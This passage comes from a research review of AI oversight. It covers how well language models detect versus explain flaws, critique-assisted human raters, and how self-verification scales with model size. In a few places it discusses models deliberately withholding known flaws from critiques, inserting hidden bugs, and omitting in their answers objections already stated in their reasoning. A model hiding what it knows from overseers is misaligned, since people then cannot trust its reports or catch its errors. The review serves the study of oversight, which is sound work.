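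Dividing the gain by the room for improvement, 1 − p, gives the relative gap, which simplifies to

relative gap = 1 − b / s

The relative gap is 1 − 0.50/0.74 ≈ 0.32 for Model A and 1 − 0.60/0.915 ≈ 0.34 for Model B. Model B's verifier accepts a larger share of flawed answers, which lowers the relative gap. But it also accepts a much larger share of all answers, mostly because more of them are right, and this raises the relative gap by slightly more.

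If a verifier with Model A's error rates checked Model B's answers, the gain would be 4.2 points. The actual gain fell from 13.0 to 3.4 points, so the better generator accounts for nearly all of the fall and the change in the verifier for less than one point. The relative gap rose from 0.32 to 0.34, but it would have risen to 0.42 if the verifier's error rates had stayed the same. The relative gap can therefore rise even when the verifier has become worse at catching errors.

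The right measure depends on how much harm a mistake does. If mistakes are roughly equally harmful and people can repair them later, average quality matters most, so the useful figures are accuracy after filtering and the number of undetected errors. Model B is clearly better on both. About one in 15 of its accepted answers is wrong, compared with more than one in four for Model A.

For rare, severe errors, the important figure is the share that the verifier misses, and researchers should measure it on severe errors specifically. Suppose each model writes one disastrous answer in every 1,000 and its verifier misses disasters as often as other errors. Out of 100 disastrous answers in 100,000, Model A's verifier would miss 50 and Model B's would miss 60. Catching all 100 would raise average accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a gap based on average accuracy would hardly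 reflect the difference between the verifiers. The generator's overall accuracy wouldn't help much either, since a generator can stop making thousands of ordinary mistakes without making fewer disastrous ones.

Greater use can also increase the number of undetected errors, even when the error rate is lower. If people give Model A 100 tasks but give Model B 1,000 because they trust it more, they might miss 20 errors from Model A and 60 from Model B.

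Rejections by Model B's verifier are also less informative. Out of 100 answers, Model A's verifier rejects 26, of which 20 are flawed. Model B's verifier rejects 8.5 on average, of which 4 are flawed. More than half of Model B's rejections are therefore false alarms, so people who investigate them may begin to ignore them.

### What a gap can't show

The gaps can't reveal flaws that both the discriminator and the critic miss. For example, the CD gap can be zero even when the model misses half the flaws. Saunders and colleagues accept that on difficult tasks developers may not know what G and D are, because nobody can supply correct labels. Developers might then have to keep improving critiques without knowing how much the critiques still miss.

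Planted flaws, like those in the earlier test with deliberately misleading answers, avoid part of this problem. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the gaps, describes using planted flaws to measure how quickly and accurately people judge answers with different kinds of assistance. But researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, and a model may make other kinds of error.

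Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Leike's essay discusses a hypothetical AI system that predicts biological processes very well but struggles to explain them. It could design a drug without being able to explain how it works. Even with equally capable assistants, people couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without running trials, and trials wouldn't detect a side effect that takes a very long time to appear. A CD gap might show that the system's verdicts on drugs are better than its critiques, but only if researchers had reliable safety data to compare them with.

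The size of the CD gap also depends on what people accept as an explanation. The same essay gives the example of prime numbers. Statistical tests can quickly establish whether a large number is prime, but finding a divisor of a number that isn't prime can be very hard. If people insist on seeing a divisor, a model could correctly classify a number as not prime and still have no acceptable critique. Leike points out that people can learn how the statistical tests work and accept their results as evidence. The critic's ability would be the same either way, but the measured CD gap would be larger if people insisted on a divisor.

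He also considers what to do when there is no evidence to give. If a model writes code that relies on an unexplained intuition that some number is prime, an assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and people can reject the code. This protects them whether the intuition is sound or the model is trying to insert a bug, but it lowers the true positive rate because they reject some good code. The method also requires the assistant to notice that the code depends on an unsupported claim.

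A positive CD gap doesn't show whether the model is unable to explain a flaw or is able to but doesn't. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to imitate human-written critiques, and note that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. It might leave out a flaw because its training examples didn't include that kind, even if it could describe the flaw after different training. A model might also deliberately withhold a criticism, which would produce the same gap.

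Leike argues that a model would have great difficulty hiding relevant knowledge from a discriminator, because training on labeled answers should find any simple pattern in the model's internal activity that predicts the labels. If he is right, D is a fairly good measure of what the model has detected, at least where the labels are correct. The argument is weaker for the many later studies that only prompt a model for a verdict. A model that withholds a flaw from its critique could also withhold it from a prompted verdict, which would make the CD gap zero.

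Further training can settle some cases. If developers reward a critic for valid critiques and the CD gap shrinks because C rises, the model was capable of explaining more than it had. If the gap remains, the flaws may be impossible to put into words, or the training may have been inadequate. Saunders and colleagues warn that the gap could remain large even after much effort to reduce it.

### An optimistic and a sceptical reading

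In his 2022 essay, Leike bases his optimism on the principle that evaluation is generally easier than generation. For example, most people can compare two smartphones, but very few could build a better one. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. (Committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't prove that either committee is right.) In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he presents the same principle as a common theme of the methods that train AI systems to help with supervision. If the principle holds, the GD and GC gaps should stay positive as models grow, and the CD gap should be small or shrink as developers train better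 critics. Leike found the CD gap in the 2022 paper surprisingly small, but he was worried that it didn't shrink with model size. His argument requires the principle to hold only until people can use AI systems to do much of the research on making later systems safe. It also allows a critic to leave some flaws unmentioned if people have another way to find them.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, takes the sceptical side in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, one of the originators of AI safety via debate. Wentworth expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and that would have been worth the cost to him to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same of alignment research delegated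 to AI systems, since people don't know what to pay attention to when they judge it. The post makes no prediction about the gaps, but its argument implies that the GD and GC gaps could stay positive at every scale and the CD gap could close while raters, discriminators and critics all missed the same important flaws. Falling GD and GC gaps would support Wentworth's view, but stable ones would be weak evidence against it unless the ground truth came from much deeper investigation than raters usually carry out. A reply under the post calls the disagreement very testable but costly to test for this reason.

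One objection in that discussion is that more research would reveal possible improvements in almost anything, so finding some doesn't show that the purchase was a mistake. A buyer with an hour for research needs a choice that is good given that hour. The same reasoning applies to oversight if errors are tolerable and people can correct them later, but it is much less reassuring if a single undetected error could be disastrous.

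The two readings also draw on different kinds of checks. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* observes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while checking that it works takes very little time. The discussion under Wentworth's post describes someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app and has to make sure the code has no security holes. Writing a precise enough specification for a formal check could take as much work as writing the code. Both kinds of check may apply to the same software, so a GD gap measured on whether the code runs is weak evidence of whether anyone would detect a security hole. The *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a middle position, that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. If so, the gaps could persist on the parts that are easy to check and close on the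 rest, and an average over both would hide the difference.

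## The first measurements, on summaries and small formal tasks

Saunders and colleagues measured generation, discrimination and critique on summaries, which people had to judge, and on four formal tasks that a program could judge. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. But the discriminator outperformed the critic by about the same margin at every model size.

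### The tasks and the training

In the main task, topic-based summarization, a summary covers one aspect of a text, such as the setting of the Minecraft story. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose topics that needed more than a keyword search, and typically added one that the text didn't cover, so that the right answer was empty.

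Contractors first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. The contractors then criticized that model's summaries. After the researchers trained the model further, the contractors judged its critiques. The final training data for this task contained about 15,000 critiques, 31,000 verdicts on whether an answer had a flaw and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. The discriminator therefore had about twice as many examples as the critic, which may explain some of its lead. All five models learned only by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning, which would have rewarded a critic for critiques that people accepted.

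The formal tasks needed no human labels, because a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What the model has to do | What a valid critique names |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Set the variables of a logical formula to true or false so that every clause holds | A clause that doesn't hold |
| Alphabetize | Put a list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
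| RACE | Answer two multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right choice |

For example, if a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The researchers adjusted the difficulty, for instance by changing the number of digits, so that most models could solve some but not all of the problems.

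On the formal tasks, each model learned to judge and criticize answers written by a model of its own size, so models of different sizes trained on different mistakes. Any trend with size on these tasks therefore partly reflects differences in the training data. On summaries, all five models trained on the same data.

### What the critiques did for human raters

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people by asking labelers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries. The summaries came from the largest model, from people who wrote them honestly, and from people who had planted a hard-to-spot flaw. Half the time, the labelers also saw eight critiques by the largest model, sorted by its own estimate of their helpfulness.

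| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that labelers found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of labelers' critiques that were valid, on misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |

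The labelers found about 50% more flaws with help and took about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but the labelers also found more major and critical ones.

Labelers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that the labelers accepted them too readily. The planted flaws help to distinguish these explanations, because the people who planted them judged whether the other labelers' critiques were valid. The share of valid critiques barely fell when labelers had the model's help, so they were probably not accepting many more invalid critiques. Even with that help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

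In an earlier trial, labelers found more flaws when they had more critiques, averaging 0.74 flaws per answer without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. Adding supporting quotations saved them a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws.

Critiques were less useful when labelers had to choose the better of two answers, a common way of collecting human ratings for training. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made a single labeler's choices more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment.

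All the critiques came from the largest model, so these experiments show that critiques can help people but not whether that help keeps pace as models grow.

### Larger models as critics of their own summaries

Saunders and colleagues had each model criticize its own summaries and asked labelers whether the critiques were helpful. The share of helpful critiques rose with scale, even though the larger models' summaries were harder to criticize. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best.

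Larger models wrote fewer summaries with obvious flaws, so an increase in such flaws cannot explain the rise. The rise also remained when the researchers counted only summaries in which labelers had found a flaw themselves. They then paired critics and generators of different sizes. Larger critics wrote more helpful critiques, and summaries by larger generators were harder to criticize. When critic and generator grew together, the improvement in the critic outweighed the added difficulty. In its own account of the work, OpenAI concluded that scale had improved critique-writing more than summary-writing.

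This is the study's strongest evidence that oversight keeps pace, but it has limits. The measure counts only flaws that labelers found unaided, so it leaves out the ones they would most need help finding. The training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, although the researchers expected this to have little effect. The best model's critiques were still helpful much less often than human ones. On the formal tasks, self-critiques of wrong answers also generally improved with scale, but less consistently.

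Saunders and colleagues see no strong reason to believe the improvement is a fundamental trend. They don't know whether it would persist if developers trained both the generator and the critic with reinforcement learning.

As another check on the critiques, the researchers had models use them to revise their own summaries. Large models improved their summaries this way, while small models got little or no benefit. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the critique was selected from several by its helpfulness score. When the large model wrote eight revisions without critiques and the discriminator picked the best, the result was possibly even better. A model may not need to put a flaw into words to correct it, so the main reason to have models write critiques is to help the people who read them.

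### Better critiques and a gap that doesn't close

The gaps measured on summaries look less encouraging at first. The GD and GC gaps were both positive, so selecting by verdicts or by critiques improved the summaries, and both gaps may have grown slightly with scale. The CD gap was also positive but showed no trend.

This is consistent with the finding that larger models are better at criticizing themselves. That finding is about how many of the flaws in its own answers a model can explain, while the CD gap is the difference between how often it rejects flawed answers and how often it can explain what is wrong with them. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model rejects 50 out of 100 flawed summaries and explains the flaw in 35 of those, while a larger model rejects 70 and explains the flaw in 55. The larger model explains 20 more flaws, but both models reject 15 summaries without a valid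 explanation.

In this example, the share of rejected summaries left unexplained falls from 30% to 21%. The CD gap can therefore stay flat while the model explains a growing proportion of what it detects. Something like this happened on summaries if the GD and GC gaps really grew while the CD gap stayed flat, but the growth was too slight and uncertain to establish that it did.

The two findings are also based on different standards for critiques. Even a critique of a spelling mistake counts as helpful, but critiques raise C only if they show which of two summaries is worse.

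In this study, people who checked critiques could expect better summaries from larger models, but the CD gap provided no evidence that those models left fewer detected flaws unexplained.

### Different signs on the formal tasks

On the formal tasks, the GD and GC gaps were positive wherever a model could do the task at all. The CD gap was less consistent, positive on 3-SAT but negative on Addition and RACE. In their appendix, Saunders and colleagues also list Alphabetize as having a negative CD gap, though they don't list it in their main results. That gap may have been small or may have changed sign between models.

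RACE shows how much the checking program can help the critic. A task has two questions with four choices each, so an answer has only six possible corrections. A critic picking at random would correct a wrong answer at least one time in six, and the program would reject all its bad guesses. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques on RACE were close to perfect, and noted that criticizing was easier there than knowing when to criticize.

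With larger models, the CD gap may have decreased on most of the formal tasks, but it increased on RACE. When the gap is negative, an increase towards zero means that the verdicts are catching up with the critiques, which the researchers expected to happen with scale. On Addition, a further decrease would mean that the critiques' lead over the verdicts was growing.

These results make it risky to extrapolate from small formal tasks to realistic ones. Saunders and colleagues expect the CD gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

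### Signs that critiques are a fragile training signal

The main results involve a choice between two summaries, which is an easy test for a critic. Selection by critiques worked better with four summaries than with two, but possibly worse with eight than with four, although the results were noisy. If the drop is real, it is worrying, because training a generator against a critic's judgements would favour answers that escape criticism much more strongly than picking one of eight does.

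In this test, the gains from critiques also didn't appear to grow with model size, while the gains from the discriminator's verdicts seemed to grow slightly. This weakens the already tentative evidence that the GC gap on summaries grows with scale.

In the test with honest and deliberately misleading answers, the largest model's critique-based choices became more accurate as it wrote more critiques, but their accuracy levelled off below that of its direct verdicts. Extra computation on critiques therefore seemed unable to close this gap.

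Saunders and colleagues conclude that a simple two-step debate would probably work less well for this task than training on people's direct judgements. In such a debate, one model answers, another criticizes, and a judge accepts the answer only if the critique isn't helpful. They add that larger models might change this, and that the comparison may be unfair to critiques because the helpfulness score doesn't measure severity.

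A critic's advantage over a discriminator also depends on the kind of mistakes labelers make. If they miss flaws at random, through occasional carelessness, a discriminator trained on enough of their labels can still learn to detect those flaws. The critic's advantage is larger when a certain kind of flaw fools nearly everyone, as with the unknown security vulnerability described earlier. The researchers suspected that the mistakes in their summary labels were mostly random, so their results on this task may understate the value of critiques.

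The task was also easy: judging a summary took people up to about ten minutes, which left little room for help to make a difference. The researchers warn that positive results might not carry over to harder tasks. It is unclear what critiques should achieve on subjective tasks, where people want different things and someone may criticize any answer.

### Later studies of summaries

Nobody appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison across model sizes on any task with models from 2025 or 2026, though later studies cover parts of it. Saunders and colleagues predicted that their experiment would be difficult to replicate because it needed large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training.

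*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) compared how well models judged sentences summarizing news articles with how well they explained their verdicts. The flaws were simple swaps, such as "he" for "she" in a sentence about the television presenter Mary Berry. People checked more than 3,600 explanations by 16 models. Nine models gave a fully correct explanation less than 10% of the time, and only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard did so more than half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the sentences more accurately than Claude 1.3 but gave only about half as many correct explanations.

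In another test, Laban and colleagues looked at 101 summaries that GPT-4 had rejected but human raters had labeled as sound. In 80 cases, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error. Scoring GPT-4 against the human labels would have counted those 80 correct rejections as mistakes, which supports the concern about using ordinary raters as ground truth. The explanations were useful because they let a person discover that the labels were wrong.

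Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) made the closest later comparison of discrimination (D) and critique (C) on summaries, in *SummExecEdit*. They collected 4,241 summaries, half of them with a planted factual error, and asked 22 models to detect and explain the errors. An explanation earned 1 point if entirely correct, half a point if partly correct and nothing otherwise. GPT-4o graded the explanations using reference explanations from the model that had planted the error.

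Two generations of Meta's Llama models can be compared by parameter count. The table's figures for sound summaries are derived from the models' overall accuracy.

| Model | Flawed summaries rejected | Sound summaries rejected | Average points for detecting and explaining | Average points when told there is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 62% | 0.18 | 0.46 |
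| Llama 3, 70 billion | 42% | 7% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 52% | 10% | 0.39 | 0.58 |

Llama 3.1 improved with scale at both judging summaries and explaining their flaws, but these scores can't show which improved more. If D is the share of flawed summaries rejected and C is the points for detecting and explaining flaws, the difference between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.13 with scale. This doesn't show that the CD gap is closing, because the small model also rejected most of the sound summaries, so many of its correct rejections were probably luck. Subtracting the share of sound summaries rejected from the share of flawed ones leaves 7 percentage points for the small model and 42 for the large one. Best-of-N selection would have avoided this problem.

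Thorat and colleagues also found 60 flawed summaries that all 22 models accepted, so a CD gap couldn't reveal these errors.

Data from *UniSumEval* (2024) show how well a fixed checker performs as the models writing the summaries get stronger. The checker, a language model, marked individual sentences as right or wrong, and people corrected its marks. The published counts let us calculate the share of errors the checker missed.

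| Who wrote the summaries | Sentences with an error | Errors that the checker missed | Undetected errors, as a share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older systems, not large language models | 19% | 7% | 1.4% |
| Open-source language models | 8% | 29% | 2.5% |
| Proprietary language models | 5% | 54% | 2.8% |

The proprietary models made far fewer errors than the older systems, yet about twice as many of their sentences contained an error that the checker missed. *UniSumEval* attributes this to subtler errors, such as slight misrepresentations of the source. The two groups of models differ in more than scale, and people who correct the checker's marks may overlook some of the same errors it does. Still, the counts suggest that a checker has to improve just to keep the number of undetected errors from rising.

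Explanations of errors are also hard to grade, because people disagree about where the errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same longer summaries, and their overlap score was 0.34 on the looser of two measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's overlap with one of them was 0.19.

### Recent evidence from other tasks

The 2022 study couldn't determine whether models were unable to explain the flaws they detected or just didn't. Models that reason in text before answering offer a way to investigate this. *RPCBench* (2026) asked seven such models for recommendations, using requests that rested on a faulty premise. In 26.9% of the cases where a model's reasoning identified the faulty premise, its final answer didn't mention it. These omissions can't be due to inability, because the model had already put the problem into words. Someone who read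 only the answers would have missed 6,625 of these objections, all of which were in the reasoning.

*DistressBench* (2026), which uses replies to people in crisis, comes closer to comparing generation, discrimination and critique. It tested 22 models on criteria that their own replies had failed to meet. Only 4.1% of the lost credit came from cases where a model couldn't tell a text that met the criterion from one that didn't. When a model received its own account of what its reply had lacked, it met the criterion 53.2% of the time. This suggests that the models recognized good replies much more reliably than they could produce or describe them. But the test made recognition easy by stating the criterion, which a critic helping a person would have to think of unprompted.

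*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) shows why the 2022 study's common scale matters. Across eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while the share of critiques whose verdict a stronger model agreed with stayed between 88% and 96%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 16% of the questions correctly, but the stronger model agreed with 95% of its critiques. Subtracting the first share from the second would give GPT-3.5 Turbo a gap of 79 points and the model with the most correct answers a negative gap. The difference between these gaps would mostly reflect better answers, and it wouldn't show whether either model's critiques could help a person choose between two of that model's answers.

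## How self-checking changes with pretraining compute

Saunders and colleagues had five models and no clean measure of scale. Song and colleagues measured scale by pretraining compute. They tested 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. They also ran tests on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark. Each model judged 128 of its own answers to every question, and a filter removed the low-scoring ones.

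### A rising relative gap and a flat absolute one

The relative gap rose with pretraining compute when models wrote a short justification and then scored the answer from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points, and that the slope differs between model families. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. The Qwen-1.5 family has the most sizes, and gains are in percentage points of accuracy on GSM8K.

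| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gain with reasoned scores | Relative gap with reasoned scores | Gain with multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% | −1.42 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% | 2.70 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% | 4.63 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% | 7.42 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% | −5.61 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% | −1.98 |
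| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% | 4.75 |

The filter for reasoned scores kept answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. For each question, the multiple-choice filter kept the 20% of answers to which the model assigned the highest probability of being correct.

In this family, the relative gap dips between 4 and 7 billion parameters, although Song and colleagues call its rise monotonic. With a threshold of 9 instead of 8, the 7-billion-parameter model's relative gap is slightly negative. In the other families the relative gap rises at every step, for example from 1.6% to 14.3% in Qwen-2, but each family has only two to four sizes. The researchers describe their scaling analysis as primarily observational and call for a more extensive study.

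The gains are also small. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.6% to 77.0%, so about 23 of every 100 answers that passed the filter were still wrong.

A larger model's relative gap can rise just because its answers are better, as in the earlier example of Models A and B. The formula from that example gives a rough estimate of this effect if we treat all questions as equally hard. Filtering closed 4.3% of the room for improvement for the 4-billion-parameter model, 6.2% for the 32-billion model and 9.7% for the 72-billion model. The table's figures are higher because they average over questions. If the two larger models had been no better than the 4-billion model at telling right answers from wrong ones, their figures would have been 5.9% and 6.3%. Better answers alone could therefore explain most of the rise up to 32 billion parameters, and only the 72-billion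 model was clearly better at judging its answers. But if larger models make subtler errors, even maintaining the same skill at judging answers would be progress.

The trend also depends on how the model gives its judgement. With multiple choice, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from filtering than any Qwen-1.5 model did with scores based on written reasoning, but filtering made the 14-billion-parameter model's answers considerably worse. Multiple-choice filtering tended to push accuracy on a question towards either extreme, while filtering with written reasoning raised accuracy a little on most questions.

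The methods catch partly different errors. For the 7-billion-parameter model, multiple choice alone gained 7.5 points in this comparison, a reasoned yes-or-no verdict gained 4.0, and keeping only the answers that passed both gained 9.0. Testing a model with only one method can therefore understate how many of its own errors it can detect.

As evidence about oversight, these results cover the GD gap on questions with answer keys. Nobody checked the written justifications, so the results can't show whether larger models explain more of what they detect. The models are also old, and none had the training in long reasoning that became common in 2025.

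*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) comes closer to measuring critiques. It follows OLMo-2 models through pretraining and finds that they become better at explicitly pointing out errors as compute increases. On a task where they predict a program's input, they also learn to correct some of the errors. However, the count of explicit reflections includes cases where the model never solved the task, and a model that voices more doubts doesn't necessarily give people more valid critiques.

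### Why small models gain nothing, and the case of Sudoku

Song and colleagues report that almost no method of judging their own answers helped the smallest models, even though some of those answers were right. They found the same in two older families, Pythia and OPT. Their explanation is that self-improvement requires a minimum ability to follow instructions and reason. A model that can't reliably apply a scoring rubric will give right and wrong answers similar scores.

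The paper's table suggests a narrower conclusion. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained 0.6 points with reasoned scores and 3.4 with multiple choice, while Llama-2 7B gained 0.3 and 2.2. Both models had some information about which of their answers were right, but they made little use of it in written reasoning. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model gained almost nothing with either method.

Most models gained nothing from checking their own Sudoku answers, even though a Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. The test used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with a single solution. To check a finished grid, a model only has to confirm that it keeps the given numbers and that every row, column and block contains 1 to 4. The result suggests that the gap doesn't depend only on how much easier a task is to check than to do.

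| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.66% | −0.09 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 8.82% | 16.99 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to about 26%. Llama-3.1 70B also improved, from 1.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2 percentage points. But size alone did not ensure improvement, since filtering roughly halved Llama-3 70B's already low accuracy and left Llama-2 70B's at zero.

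Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data includes people checking mathematics but few examples of anyone checking a Sudoku, so the models have to work out the procedure themselves. They acknowledge that this explanation is mostly post hoc. It fits Stechly and colleagues' objection that a task's formal complexity may be a poor guide to how well a language model performs it. A 4-by-4 grid is also tiny, while the complexity result concerns how the work grows as grids get larger.

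Overseers therefore can't assume that a model will be a useful verifier just because a task is easy to check in principle. The ability to verify may also appear abruptly as models grow. Tests of Qwen-2 only up to 7 billion parameters would have shown no sign of the 17-point gain at 72 billion.

### What happens when models train on the answers they approve

Song and colleagues also ran several rounds of self-improvement with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using yes-or-no verdicts that the models gave after reasoning. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. On MATH, this took about four rounds. With multiple-choice judgements, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap nearly vanished after one round.

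The answers also became less varied. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to be right within a few attempts, but it solved fewer questions than before when given many attempts. It had stopped producing some correct answers that were already rare, probably because the filter rejected rare correct answers and accepted common wrong ones, so training made those mistakes more frequent.

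Two further tests support this explanation. The loss of variety disappeared when the researchers filtered with the answer key, but remained when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, because that model also accepted some wrong answers.

The errors that remain after such training are therefore disproportionately ones that the model's own judgement accepts.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a mathematical description of this decline. They call the generator the solver and measure an answer's quality by the model's uncertainty about it, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. Lower uncertainty counts as better. U_s is the average uncertainty of a plain answer, U_v is that of an answer selected from N candidates, and the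 gap is G = U_s − U_v (here G is the gap, not the generator's performance). The model assumes that the gap drives both kinds of improvement:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, k and b describe how strongly the gap drives improvement, and α is larger than β because the solver is assumed to improve faster. Subtracting the second equation from the first and solving gives

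G(t) = (G(0) − b/k) × e^(−k(α − β)t) + b/k

The gap shrinks quickly at first and then levels off at b/k, which need not be zero. The solver's total improvement is proportional to the distance between the starting gap and this limit, so a model with a larger starting gap can improve more by training on its own judgements.

The curve explains over 90% of the variation across ten rounds of training on mathematics for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. This is a fairly weak test, since many processes that level off look exponential over ten points. G is also only an indirect measure of how well the model judges correctness. The selection step discards answers that the model scores poorly and then picks the one it is most certain of, so G would usually be positive even if the scores contained no information. However, Sun and colleagues report that the selected answers were more accurate than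 plain ones.

The theory describes training on a model's own answers and makes no prediction about pretraining compute, so it doesn't test the logarithmic trend, but it does suggest why later models might depart from that trend. Sun and colleagues compared three 1-billion-parameter models that had gone through different stages of training. The one with the least training after pretraining had the largest initial gap and improved fastest, while the one that had already gone through reinforcement learning had little room to improve.

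### Whether the trend holds for instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The trend doesn't hold reliably in models trained to follow instructions. Song and colleagues didn't find it in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K or in Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. They did find it in Llama-2-Chat, but that result is based on only three models. One possible reason for the missing trend is that training after pretraining can already include rounds of self-improvement.

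*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest later test, covering 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of tasks. Its measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. This is nearly the absolute GV gap, but it pools the answers to all questions, so a model can also score well by recognising which questions are hard.

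Even so, models gained little from checking themselves, and better problem-solvers gained no more than weaker ones. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models improved somewhat, while Qwen3 models and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length, improved only minimally.

Larger models judged more accurately overall and rejected fewer correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted didn't fall consistently with size. Models that solved more problems tended to have a lower true negative rate on their own work, meaning they accepted more of their own wrong answers.

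Lu and colleagues think that reasoning models gain less from self-checking because they already check their work while answering. They searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A keyword search can't show whether a model checked its work properly, and four model families are a small sample for a correlation. Comparing Qwen models before and after post-training gives stronger evidence. In both generations, post-training improved problem-solving but reduced the gain from self-checking, and the models accepted more of their own wrong answers.

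Lu and colleagues say their result appears to contradict that of Song and colleagues, and they attribute the difference to newer models. But the two studies also use different measures. Verifier gain is absolute, and Song and colleagues also found no clear trend in the absolute gap. Their 2024 trend was in the relative gap. The new finding is that some reasoning models gain very little from checking their own answers. If these models already check their work while writing an answer, people may receive better answers, but asking the same model to check again will expose few of the remaining errors.

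A smaller study, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), also found that model size is a poor guide to self-checking ability. It tested whether five models were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. On science questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 89% of the time. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, this fell to 67%, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 49%, about the same as guessing. However, the models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately, which probably put the reasoning model at a disadvantage.

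Several studies from 2026 test the scaling claim indirectly, by training models on their own judgements and comparing the improvement across sizes:

- *Rubric Curriculum RL* had models compare pairs of their own texts. After training, the new version beat the original 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion.
- *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports clearer gains at 4 and 8 billion parameters than at 0.6 and 1.7 billion, where results on two of the four tests fell slightly.
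- *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) compared Qwen3 models. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the gain rose from 3.2 to 4.6 points in mathematics and from 2.1 to 5.0 in coding, but fell from 4.4 to 2.7 in science.
- *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model often changed correct solutions into wrong ones, while models of 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training with an answer key.

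These results fit the idea that very small models are poor judges of their own work, and they show that some recent models can still learn from their own judgements. They are weaker evidence that self-checking improves steadily with scale. Training gains also depend on how much a model still has to learn from the chosen questions and how well the training method suits it, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Davidson and colleagues tested newer models, from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, but only on factual recall.

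## When the writer and the checker differ in strength

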